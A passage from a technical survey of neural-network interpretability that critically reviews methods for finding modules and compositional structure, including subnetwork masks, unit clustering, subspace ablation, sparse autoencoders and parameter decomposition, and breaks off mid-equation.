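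Their tasks combine two yes-or-no rules. In the Inside-Contact task, the network receives four images of two shapes each. In three of them, one shape lies inside the other and touches it. The network has to pick out the fourth, which breaks at least one of these conditions. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network turns each image into a vector and chooses the image whose vector is least similar to the others. Two other tasks combine Inside or Contact with Number, a rule about how many shapes an image contains. A network could solve Inside-Contact by detecting the two conditions separately, or by comparing each image with a stored template of one shape inside and touching another.

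Once a network has learned the task, the researchers freeze its weights $w$ and learn a mask $m$, which has an entry of 0 or 1 for each weight. They train the Inside mask on a new version of the task, in which the odd image is the one where neither shape is inside the other, and contact doesn't matter. The mask should minimise

$$L_{\text{Inside}}(w \odot m) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $L_{\text{Inside}}$ is the error on the Inside task, and $w \odot m$ multiplies each weight by its mask entry, so a 0 removes the weight. The term $\lVert m \rVert_1$ counts the weights that remain. Without this sparsity penalty, the mask could retain weights irrelevant to Inside, and removing the subnetwork would damage other abilities too. The penalty per weight, $\lambda$, was $10^{-8}$, so the total penalty is about 0.28 for a mask that retains all 27.9 million maskable weights of a ResNet50.

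Ordinary training adjusts numbers in small steps, which isn't possible for mask entries that can only be 0 or 1. Lepori and colleagues therefore replaced each entry with $\sigma(\beta s)$, where $s$ is an adjustable number and $\sigma$ maps its input into the range from 0 to 1. They raised $\beta$ to 200 during training, which pushed the entries towards 0 or 1. At the end, they kept only the weights with a positive $s$ in the subnetwork.

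Two tests then use the same two sets of items. On Inside items, the odd image has contact but not insideness, so only a network that can detect Inside will find it. On Contact items, the odd image has insideness but not contact. The subnetwork test runs the subnetwork alone, which should do better on Inside items than on Contact items. The ablation test removes the subnetwork and runs the remaining weights, which should do worse on Inside items than on Contact items. If the network relies on a template for the combination, both gaps should be zero. The researchers then repeat the procedure with a mask for Contact.

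### What the masks found

Lepori and colleagues applied this method to two convolutional image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and to BERT-Small, a four-layer language model. They also tried a vision transformer (ViT), but in 16 training configurations it never got above 90% on any task. Its best results were 46% on Inside-Contact, 54% on Inside-Number and 86% on Number-Contact. They left it out, so the study provides no evidence about image transformers.

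For BERT-Small, the four items were sentences. In the odd one, the verb did not match its subject in number (singular or plural), or a pronoun such as "herself" did not match the noun it refers to. The subtasks were to determine the number of each of the two words.

The researchers trained three networks per task from different random starting weights and learned three masks per subtask in each. One ResNet50 reached only 75.9% on Inside-Contact, so they used only two networks for that task. The subnetwork test gave a significant gap for all 16 subtasks across the three kinds of network, but the ablation test gave one for only eight at the 5% level. The table shows which subtasks passed and which differed from a control with random weights.

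| Network and task | Ablation gap differs from zero | Ablation gap differs from random network's |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Inside-Contact | neither | neither |
| ResNet50, Inside-Number | both | both |
| ResNet50, Number-Contact | Contact only | Contact only |
| Wide ResNet50, Inside-Contact | Contact only | no control |
| Wide ResNet50, Inside-Number | neither | no control |
| Wide ResNet50, Number-Contact | Contact only | no control |
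| BERT-Small, subject and verb | subject only | both |
| BERT-Small, pronoun and noun | both | both |

A double dissociation requires both subtasks to pass. Two of the eight rows clearly meet that standard, ResNet50 on Inside-Number and BERT-Small on pronouns. Each image row is based on two or three networks, and each BERT-Small row on six, pooled across the singular and plural versions of the task. With so few networks, some real effects may have gone undetected. Lepori and colleagues conclude that networks often carry out at least some subtasks in modular subnetworks, though most networks do not divide the task perfectly.

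They examined one of the Inside-Number networks more closely by measuring the overlap between masks, which is the number of weights that all the compared masks retain divided by the number that at least one retains. The three Inside masks overlapped almost completely, at 0.96 or more in every layer. The Number masks overlapped much less, by 0.13 to 0.52. The weights common to all Inside masks and those common to all Number masks overlapped by 0.03 to 0.32, which in every layer was less than the overlap within either set of masks. This fits a division into modules, although two random sparse masks would also share few weights.

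For ResNet50 on Number-Contact, Lepori and colleagues suggest that Contact is implemented in a small subnetwork while Number is more diffuse. Their weight counts don't fit this suggestion well. In two of the three networks, the Contact masks kept 6 to 8.2 million weights, while the Number masks kept fewer than 0.7 million.

Pretraining BERT-Small on general text made the ablation gaps more consistent, although two of the three pretrained networks failed to learn the singular pronoun task. Pretraining did not have this benefit for image networks.

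### Masks that create a function

A mask search might create a subnetwork that performs a task rather than find one the network had already learned. A large network with random weights contains so many subsets that some will perform a given task by chance. Lepori and colleagues checked for this possibility by fitting masks to untrained ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks.

The random networks also passed the subnetwork test. For ResNet50, the subnetwork gaps in trained and random networks did not differ significantly for any of the six subtasks. Finding a subnetwork that performs Inside but fails at Contact is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the trained network used that subnetwork.

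The ablation test separates trained networks from random ones better. Removing the subnetwork from a random ResNet50 left accuracy at chance on both kinds of item, so there was no gap between them. The gap in trained ResNet50s differed significantly from this in three of six cases. The exceptions were Inside and Contact in the Inside-Contact task, and Number in the Number-Contact task. In random BERT-Small networks, the gap was often in the opposite direction to the one modularity predicts. This explains how the trained networks' gap on the verb subtask could differ significantly from the random networks' gap but not from zero.

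Some of the trained networks' advantage over the random controls may also come from settings tuned only on the trained networks. For each trained network and subtask, the researchers tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting values and masked layers, and selected the one with the largest ablation gap on validation data. They then reused these settings on the random networks without a new search.

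### General damage and the choice of subtasks

Removing a large part of a network can hurt many abilities at once, and it may hurt a fragile ability more than a robust one. Suppose that detecting whether two shapes touch takes finer visual detail than counting them. Removing almost any large set of weights would then lower accuracy more on Contact items than on Number items, and the Contact mask would appear to isolate a module. The results hint at this, since Contact was the subtask that passed in all three image rows of the table where only one did. A double dissociation is stronger evidence because a difference in fragility can't produce gaps in both directions.

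The random-network control can't show which subtask is more fragile in a trained ResNet50, because an untrained one can't do either. A more direct control would remove the same number of randomly chosen weights from the trained network.

Ablation can also miss modules that are present. If two groups of units do the same job, removing one changes little. For this reason, Lepori and colleagues trained their image networks without dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step and makes networks more robust to losing parts.

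Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the researcher has to name the subtasks in advance. Consider a network that has one unit for colour and another for whether the figure belongs to the pair {red circle, blue square}, and that works out the shape from both units. Disabling the colour unit ruins both colour naming and shape naming. A test for colour and shape therefore finds no double dissociation, even though a test for colour and pair membership would find a perfect one.

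A subtask's name can also overstate what a subnetwork does. In the sentences for BERT-Small, the relevant noun was always the second word, so a subnetwork could pass as a subject detector just by checking whether that word was singular or plural. Lepori and colleagues say this doesn't matter because they are asking whether the network keeps several subtasks apart, however it performs each one. That is fair, but it means the result isn't evidence for a syntax module.

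### Grouping units without naming subtasks

Some methods need no list of subtasks. Parameter decomposition, for example, splits the weights into components. An older approach groups units that behave alike and treats each group as a module. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared two families of similarity measures and showed that the results depend on how similarity is defined.

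Upstream measures compare how units respond to inputs. The simplest is the absolute covariance of two units' activations over the $K$ inputs in a dataset:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right|$$

where $h_i(x_k)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x_k$ and $\bar h_i$ is its mean. The other upstream measure compares how sensitive the units are to small changes in each part of the input.

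Downstream measures compare what units do to the rest of the network. One of them uses the sensitivity of each output $y_o$ to each unit:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k}\sum_{o}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

The other uses second derivatives of the training error, which indicate how much the effect of one unit depends on another's activation. Lange and colleagues also included a normalised version of each measure, for a total of eight.

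Upstream and downstream measures can disagree about whether a colour unit and a shape unit are similar. If most blue figures in the data are squares, the units' activations rise and fall together, so their upstream similarity is high. But if the units feed separate outputs for colour and shape, their downstream similarity $S^{\text{out}}$ is zero. The reverse happens if the data are balanced and the outputs are replaced with a single score for "blue square". The units' covariance is then zero, but their downstream similarity is high because both contribute to that score. Upstream groups therefore reflect which features vary together in the data, while downstream groups reflect which units contribute to the same outputs.

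To find the groups, Lange and colleagues borrowed a score from network science. They set each unit's similarity to itself to zero and rescale the table of similarities so that its entries, $\tilde A_{ij}$, sum to one. For a given division into groups, the score is

$$Q = \sum_{g}\left[\sum_{i,j \in g}\tilde A_{ij} - \Big(\sum_{i \in g}\sum_{j}\tilde A_{ij}\Big)^2\right]$$

where $g$ runs over the groups. The first term is the similarity inside a group, and the second is the amount one would expect if similarity were spread according to each unit's total. An algorithm looks for the division with the highest $Q$.

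A high $Q$ can come from duplicated units alone. If a layer has two identical colour units and two identical shape units, and the data are balanced, covariance is positive within each pair of copies and zero between the pairs, so the best division has $Q = 1 - 2 \times (1/2)^2 = 1/2$. With the conjunctive code, every pair of units is equally similar, so no division scores above 0, the score for putting all units in one group. But if we delete one copy of each unit from the first layer, it still encodes colour and shape, and there is no similarity between units left to cluster.

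Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and analysed the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Dropout raised $Q$ more than any other form of regularisation they tried, although they had expected it to lower $Q$ by spreading functions over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, but units in the same group had become near-copies of each other. Dropout can thus raise this measure of modularity while making modules harder to detect by ablation.

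Measures within each family largely agreed about which units belonged together, but measures from different families agreed little. Training didn't create this divide, which was slightly larger in 500 untrained networks. The agreement among downstream measures was also mostly present before training, so it is weak evidence of learned structure. The agreement among upstream measures emerged only with training. Lange and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether digit recognition has separate subtasks, so the experiment shows that the two definitions can pick out different modules, but not how much they would differ on a task with known parts.

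Graph clustering of weights uses only the network's weights, not its activations. It treats each unit as a point and each weight as a link as strong as the weight is large, then finds groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The factor-unit network splits into two separate pieces, but the combination-unit network doesn't, because each of its hidden units links colour and shape at both its input and its output.

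Weights are only an indirect guide to what a network does. A unit's bias, a constant added to its input, may keep its output at zero on every image, yet its weights still count as strong links. Modules may also fail to specialise even when very few connections join them, as Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman found in work cited by Lange and colleagues. Clustering of either kind doesn't show what a group of units does, so finding that out still takes an experiment such as ablation.

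### Units, rotations and linear maps

All these clustering methods assume that a module is a set of whole units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) drop this assumption in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. The two-unit layer that carries the sum and the difference of the colour and shape scores gives one reason to drop it. Disabling either unit reduces colour and shape accuracy equally, to 75%. But if we remove the direction along which colour varies, which runs diagonally between the two units, colour accuracy falls to chance while shape accuracy stays at 100%.

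Saha and colleagues therefore apply a matrix $Q$ (unrelated to the clustering score) to the activations $h$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

Block $z_A$ should serve task A, $z_B$ should serve task B, and $z_{\text{res}}$ holds the remainder. The kind of matrix they allow determines the level of modularity:

- Unit modularity allows only permutations, which reorder the units, so each block is a set of whole units.
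- Orthogonal modularity allows rotations, so a block can be any set of directions at right angles to the others.
- Linear modularity allows any invertible matrix within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space, so the directions need not be at right angles.

Every permutation in this sense preserves angles and lengths, as rotations do, and every rotation is invertible, so each level includes the one before. To ablate $z_A$, the researchers set it to zero, map the result back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network carry on. They summarise the outcome in a double dissociation index:

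$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(a_1, a_2) - \max(b_1, b_2)\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the intended drop, the loss of accuracy on task $i$ when its own block is missing, and $b_i$ is the collateral drop, the loss when the other block is missing. The DDI is positive only if the smaller intended drop exceeds the larger collateral drop. Disabling whole units gives the factor-unit network a DDI of 0.5 and the combination-unit network a DDI of 0.

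Saha and colleagues write that the index approaches 1 for a perfect dissociation, but this would require accuracy to fall to zero. When a task has two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, so a perfect dissociation scores at most about 0.5. Index values from tasks with different chance levels are therefore not directly comparable.

They tested recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. Each had 256 units and learned 11 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. They mainly compared Anti, in which the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, with DM1, in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli. One set used the softplus activation function, which is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and grows without limit for positive ones. The other used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues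 had found in 2019 that tanh networks lacked the clusters of specialised units that appeared with other activation functions.

| Decomposition | Softplus DDI | Tanh DDI |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, unit ablation reveals no modules, while rotations and linear maps reveal a clear double dissociation. These figures come from ranking units by how much their activity varied in one task relative to the other. A direct search over permutations raised the tanh score only to 0.08. In the softplus networks, the linear map scored slightly below the rotation. Since every rotation is a linear map, the search evidently doesn't always find the best matrix, and small differences between scores mean little.

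In a second experiment, networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal that specified which to report. The dissociation appeared only at the linear level, where the DDI was about 0.28, compared with near zero for units and rotations. Intact networks scored 87% on both judgements and chance was 50%, so the highest possible DDI was about 0.37. Ablating the motion block reduced motion accuracy to 51% and colour accuracy to 84%. Ablating the colour block reduced colour accuracy to 56% and motion accuracy to 85%.

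Finding where a network represents information isn't enough to show that the network uses it there. In the same networks, the researchers also located the single direction whose activation best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and did the same for colour. These directions accounted for about 77% of the variance in evidence strength, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

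### Can a flexible map manufacture modules?

The more freedom the matrix has, the easier it is to find a dissociation, and in some networks one always exists. Suppose a network's colour answer depends on a weighted sum $w_c \cdot h$ of its last hidden layer $h$, and its shape answer on another sum $w_s \cdot h$. Unless the two weight vectors are multiples of each other, there is a vector $u$ with $w_c \cdot u = 1$ and $w_s \cdot u = 0$. Replacing $h$ with $h - (w_c \cdot h)\,u$ sets the colour score to zero and leaves the shape score unchanged. Swapping the roles of colour and shape gives the opposite dissociation.

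So the last hidden layer of such a network passes the linear test almost automatically. The limit on stretching excludes only cases in which the colour and shape weights, $w_c$ and $w_s$, are nearly parallel. The combination-unit network even passes the orthogonal test, despite its conjunctive code, because its colour and shape weights are already orthogonal.

The recurrent networks are a harder test. The argument above doesn't apply to them because their tasks share the same outputs and their activations pass through a nonlinear function at every time step. Saha and colleagues also report failures on pairs of tasks where one task contained the other or both shared a core computation. For these pairs, the best linear DDI across all settings was 0.05 for softplus networks and close to zero for tanh networks.

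Two further controls on the motion-and-colour networks compared the learned maps, which had an average DDI of 0.26 in these runs, with random maps and with maps learned from shuffled answers. The random maps had the same amounts of stretching and removed blocks of the same size from the same trained networks, but their DDI averaged 0.0009, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Maps learned from shuffled answers averaged 0.01, so flexibility alone did not produce the effect either.

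The scores are still somewhat inflated, even though the researchers evaluated the final maps on new trials. During training, they regularly checked how selectively each map impaired the two tasks and kept the best version, much as Lepori and colleagues selected their mask settings.

### Ablation or retrieval?

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that they used subspace ablation to show that image models separate content from style and language models separate syntax from meaning. Their methods section describes a different test for these models. They trained a map so that images of the same scene had similar vectors in one block and images in the same artistic style had similar vectors in another. They then looked up each test image's nearest neighbours within each block. This procedure does not disable anything and measure the resulting loss of ability, as ablation would.

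Reordering the units of Swin-Base, an image transformer, barely separated style from content. An image's neighbours in the style block were 1.1 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content block. Rotation raised this ratio to 7.2, and a general linear map raised it to 16.1. For content, the ratios were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most of the other image models gave similar results, but separation was weak in the ResNets. In the language models, linear maps and rotations separated syntax from meaning far better than reordering did.

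Controls suggest that the separation is real. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels, and it also failed when they tried to separate an image's content from its digit category, which is impossible in principle because the content determines the category.

These findings about representations show that content and style occupy different directions in a layer, which resembles disentanglement up to a linear map. They do not show how later layers use those directions. A network whose later layers always used content and style together would give the same retrieval results as one that processed them separately. Saha and colleagues propose testing this by removing the content block and checking whether object recognition fails while texture judgements survive.

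## Do activations show what a network computes?

Activations depend on the data as well as the weights, so a pattern in the data can appear in a layer's activations even if nothing later in the network uses it.

The problem is most pressing for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to find meaningful directions in a layer without listing the factors beforehand. An SAE approximates each activation pattern $h$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_j$:

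$$h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The directions usually far outnumber the units in the layer, but training pushes almost all the coefficients $z_j$ to zero on any one input. Researchers call each direction, together with its coefficient, a latent. They interpret a latent by looking for what the inputs that activate it have in common.

### How a layer can mislead

Suppose a network adds two numbers, and the pairs in its training data all lie on a spiral when plotted. The network would add other pairs just as well, but its activations on this data will trace a distorted spiral, and a method that searches activations for structure will find it. Real data contain far more regularities than a network of limited size could use, so fully describing the activations may be harder than fully describing the computation.

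Even when a network uses a structure, it may divide that structure differently from the SAE. For example, a quantity such as a word's position in a text might vary along a curve in activation space. An SAE with 500 latents might cover the curve with 500 short segments, while later layers might respond to only 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and very closely in the few places where the task requires fine distinctions. The activations alone don't show where those places are.

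An SAE can also hide compositional structure. Imagine a layer with one unit each for red, blue, circle and square, so that every image of a coloured shape activates two units. This code is additive, with a tree reconstruction error of 0. An SAE with four latents could reconstruct it exactly by giving each colour and each shape a latent, with two active per image. It could also give each combination a latent, with one active per image, and training favours this solution because it is sparser. The researcher would then conclude that the layer represents blue squares as a single feature rather than blue and square separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, the sparser solution needs 100 latents, so an SAE with 20 couldn't learn it. The features a researcher finds in a layer can therefore depend on the size of the SAE. Which description fits the computation depends on whether later layers read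 colour and shape separately, which this layer's activations don't show.

The last problem is that activations also contain by-products of computation. Suppose ten units help to approximate $x^2$. Each outputs $\max(0, a_i x + b_i)$, and the next layer takes a weighted sum of the ten. The activations trace a bent line through ten-dimensional space, but only the direction given by the outgoing weights affects the result. An SAE will return several directions, and there is no reason to expect the important one to be among them. That direction is easy to find from the outgoing weights in this small case, but much harder to find if 40,000 units approximate 80,000 functions, with ten units for each function, because every unit then contributes to 20 functions on average. The by-products may also look meaningful, since they tend to be active when their function is in use.

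### Is another description good enough?

People who work with SAEs can reasonably reply that an SAE that finds "blue square" and "blue circle" still shows that the layer distinguishes colours and shapes, and that anyone who wants to know what blue does downstream can add up the effects of the two latents. They can also argue that networks don't have human concepts to begin with, so every description in our terms is a translation, and a readable translation may be more useful than an exact one. Training the SAE to preserve the network's output as well as the activations also makes it less likely to represent unused structure like the spiral.

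Critics reply that the same defence would work for individual units. Unit activations describe the layer perfectly, with no reconstruction error, and one could in principle work out from later layers which combinations of units matter. But a decomposition is supposed to identify those combinations itself. The comparison is a bit unfair to SAEs, because people can often interpret a latent but usually can't interpret a single unit. That is a good reason to use SAEs to find out which concepts a network distinguishes. It doesn't help determine whether the network processes colour and shape separately, because the unit and SAE descriptions differ on that point.

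### Meaningful features in untrained networks

To check what the usual scores for SAEs measure, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used networks with random weights, which have not adapted to the data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of the same models. Some versions had the weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In a control version, each token (a word or piece of a word) received a new random vector every time it occurred, so latents had nothing consistent to respond to.

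For 100 latents per SAE, another language model wrote an explanation of what activated the latent. It then judged, from the explanation alone, whether marked tokens activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In small models the random versions scored lower, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

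The latents did differ between trained and random models. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. A latent that responds only to "the" is very easy to explain, so it scores well even in a model that has learned nothing.

A random network can have such latents because multiplication by a matrix preserves sparse structure. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ has few nonzero entries, then the next layer receives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse coefficients $z$ but new directions, the columns of $WD$. Random networks may also create sparsity. In a toy experiment, the outputs of an untrained two-layer network were almost as sparse for unstructured noise as for structured inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether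 preserved or created sparsity explains the result for Pythia.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show that SAEs on trained models find only trivial features. They also cite work on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Language may be unusual because rare words often coincide with specific meanings, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. The study does show that we can't infer learned computation from a good average score, much as the raw-pixel baseline in an earlier section showed that we can't credit a network with structure already present in the image.

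### One function, many representations

A representation can also vary while the function stays the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for two-layer linear networks, which compute $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$ and have the hidden representation $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)$$

so we can replace $h$ with $Qh$ and correct for the change in the next layer. As with the rotated and stretched codes earlier, this can change disentanglement and topographic similarity but leaves additive structure intact.

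The hidden layer can also carry input differences that don't matter to the task, provided that the second layer cancels them, and this is enough to change additivity. Let the inputs be the conjunctive code for the red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, and let the outputs be the colour and shape scores. The network then has to compute

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

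If $W_1$ copies the input and $W_2 = A$, the hidden layer is conjunctive. If $W_1 = A$ and $W_2$ copies its input, the hidden layer is the factor code. The two networks give the same output for every input, but the tree reconstruction error is 1/2 for the conjunctive layer and 0 for the factor code.

Braun, Grant and Saxe derived equations for the complete set of weights that minimise the training error. In much of this set, a network can have almost any hidden representation. One network classified items in a hierarchy correctly while its hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. This flexibility undermines representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both. When networks with flexible representations moved at random through the set of solutions, their RSA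 scores fluctuated unpredictably, even when the networks being compared computed the same function.

Trained networks nevertheless tend to have orderly representations, so something must favour them. Low error on new data doesn't do so in these linear networks, and neither does robustness to noisy inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the extra error grows with

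$$\lVert W_1 X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$$

where $X$ contains all the inputs and the norms add up squared entries. In the example above, this comes to 8 for the conjunctive hidden layer and 6 for the factor code. The lowest possible value is about 5.5, and every network that reaches it has an additive hidden layer, because it has dropped the input differences that the task doesn't need. Weight regularisation, which also favours small weights, may therefore be one reason why measured representations often do reflect the task.

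The proof covers only linear networks, but a test on handwritten digits gave a similar result for a nonlinear one. The researchers started with an ordinary trained network whose representations reflected the digit classes. They then used a special optimisation procedure to reshape its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. This shows that function does not determine representation, but it gives little evidence of how far the two diverge under ordinary training.

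### Easy features dominate

Ordinary training can also produce a mismatch between a network's activations and what it computes, though a less dramatic one. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network from their earlier experiments that learned to classify two features of a string of binary digits. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, although the final step was a linear classification for both.

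Methods that treat variance as a measure of importance will mostly pick up the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues compared networks using RSA, those trained on both features looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features.

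Part of the imbalance arises because networks tend to learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part arises because networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to compute "exactly one of a and b is on", a network could use one unit for "a without b" and another for "b without a", or one for "at least one" and another for "both". Neither pair of units determines the other, so two networks can compute the same feature correctly and share little of its representation.

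The same bias affects the additive fit $R^2$. If a factor accounts for 5% of the variance, representing it in a completely non-additive way lowers $R^2$ by at most about 0.05, even if half of the network's answers depend on that factor. Uselis and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the activations so that all directions count equally, but most of those directions may be irrelevant. In the network with two features, only two directions of the last hidden layer can affect the answers.

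### Measuring every layer

A researcher can record every layer on a wide range of inputs, then change the activations along each direction and check whether the outputs change as expected. This would resolve the ambiguity in most of the examples so far. Moving the two inputs off the spiral would show that the network only adds them, and changing the ten units that approximate $x^2$ would identify the direction that affects the output. The factor-unit and combination-unit networks of the previous section share an input layer but have different hidden layers, so measuring both layers would tell them apart. With enough inputs and interventions, the record would amount to a description of what every layer does.

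This defence mostly succeeds, but it relies on interventions. The structure in the activations suggests what to test, and the interventions' effect on the outputs provides the evidence, as in the ablation tests of the previous section. Even a good compositionality score for one layer therefore provides only a hypothesis about the computation. Later layers may also lose the structure that an earlier one had.

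Interventions can still miss parts of a network's computation. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools such as regression and clustering, which favour the features that carry the most variance. A successful intervention shows that a feature matters, but not that researchers have found all the features that do. A strong intervention can also mask other contributions, so that one mechanism among several looks like the only one.

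Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is scrambled, yet decrypting it gives the correct value for that step. A system could therefore carry out a perfectly systematic, compositional computation even though none of its representations looked compositional under any simple rule. The technique is too slow for most practical uses, and pressure towards efficiency may keep real networks from using such codes.

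### Writing the weights as a sum

Another way to study the computation is to start from the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and writes it as a sum of components:

$$\theta^* \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

Each $P_c$ has as many entries as $\theta^*$, so a component can involve any units in any layers. Many sets of components would sum to $\theta^*$, and APD uses three objectives to choose among them.

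Faithfulness requires the components to add up to the original weights, and the loss is the mean squared difference. Minimality requires few components per input. For each input $x$, APD estimates from gradients how much each component contributes to the output, adds up only the top few to get a reduced set of weights $\kappa(x)$, and penalises the difference between the two outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$$

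Simplicity requires each component to contain as little machinery as possible. Ideally this would mean a low total rank, where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can output. Rank only takes whole values, which makes it hard to optimise, so APD penalises a smooth substitute computed from the singular values $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ of each active component's matrix in layer $l$:

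$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}} \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p, \qquad 0 < p < 1$$

In the factor-unit network, the natural components are the colour weights $P_C$ and the shape weights $P_S$. A blue square needs both, but a blue circle, with the input (1,0), needs only $P_C$. Merging the two would add weights that the blue circle doesn't need, which the simplicity objective discourages. In the combination-unit network, each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights form a natural component, and each image needs only one component. An ideal decomposition would therefore distinguish the two networks, even though they have the same input representation.

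APD should also avoid the SAE's mistake of splitting colour and shape into combinations. Suppose we gave the factor-unit network one component for blue squares ($P_C + P_S$), one for blue circles ($P_C$) and one for red squares ($P_S$). Each image would need at most one component, but the three components add up to twice the network's actual weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that faithfulness rules out this kind of splitting. However, a fourth component, $-(P_C + P_S)$, would correct the total without being needed on any image, and APD guards against this only through its estimates of which components matter.

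Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network compressed 5 input features into 2 hidden units, and another compressed 40 into 10. APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.996, but they were 6 to 11% too short. Standard matrix factorisation could have found no more than 2 components in the first network and 10 in the second. A third network used 50 units to approximate 100 functions. APD recovered a component for each function, though some components also computed part of another function. When the researchers spread the 50 units over two layers, APD still found the functions, but with more such overlaps.

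These are toy networks, and APD was impractical for anything much larger. Every component uses as much memory as the whole network, and the results often depended on extensive tuning. The gradient estimates can be unreliable, and the simplicity penalty still favours mechanisms within a single layer.

### From toy networks to a language model

The next version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), needs less compute because it splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction and produces an output along another. The method also trains a separate network to predict how important each piece is for a given input, and checks the predictions by randomly weakening pieces that should not matter.

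In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the random checks with adversarial ones. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), gives each piece $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 and lets it be multiplied by any number $m_c$ from $g_c$ to 1. A piece with importance 1 must therefore stay intact, while one with importance 0 can be kept, scaled down or removed. An optimiser searches for the permitted values that change the output most, and training reduces that change.

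This rules out the false decomposition in the colour-and-shape example. When the input is a blue square, the network needs only the blue-square component, so removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. But removing only the negative component would leave twice the proper weights and change the output.

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed it 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. In a comparison where they increased the number of pieces allowed up to eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, SAE-like networks that predict a layer's output from its input, used nearly all the extra latents they were given. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep splitting mechanisms when allowed more pieces.

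VPD also found mechanisms that are spread across multiple components of the architecture. A transformer's attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, consist of several parallel heads. In one layer, a single pair of pieces directed attention to recent tokens across several heads, and removing one of the pair sharply reduced that attention. A search that treated each head as a possible module would have found only part of this mechanism.

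The decomposition is far from exact. The model's original prediction error was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 under random weakening of the unimportant pieces, and to 2.94 when only pieces with nonzero importance remained. The model had already reached an error of 2.94 after about 12% of its training computation. The gap was larger under hostile weakening, where the divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and over 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but these figures make it hard to treat the pieces as the model's actual mechanisms.

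VPD also assumes that networks are modular, meaning they don't use all their mechanisms on every input. The small number of important pieces supports that assumption only as far as those pieces reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Tying weights to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, bring activations back in. Their September 2026 method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), also uses rank-one pieces, but it pairs each one with a latent of an SAE that it trains at the same time. For a weight matrix with input $x$ and output $y$, the reconstruction is

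$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

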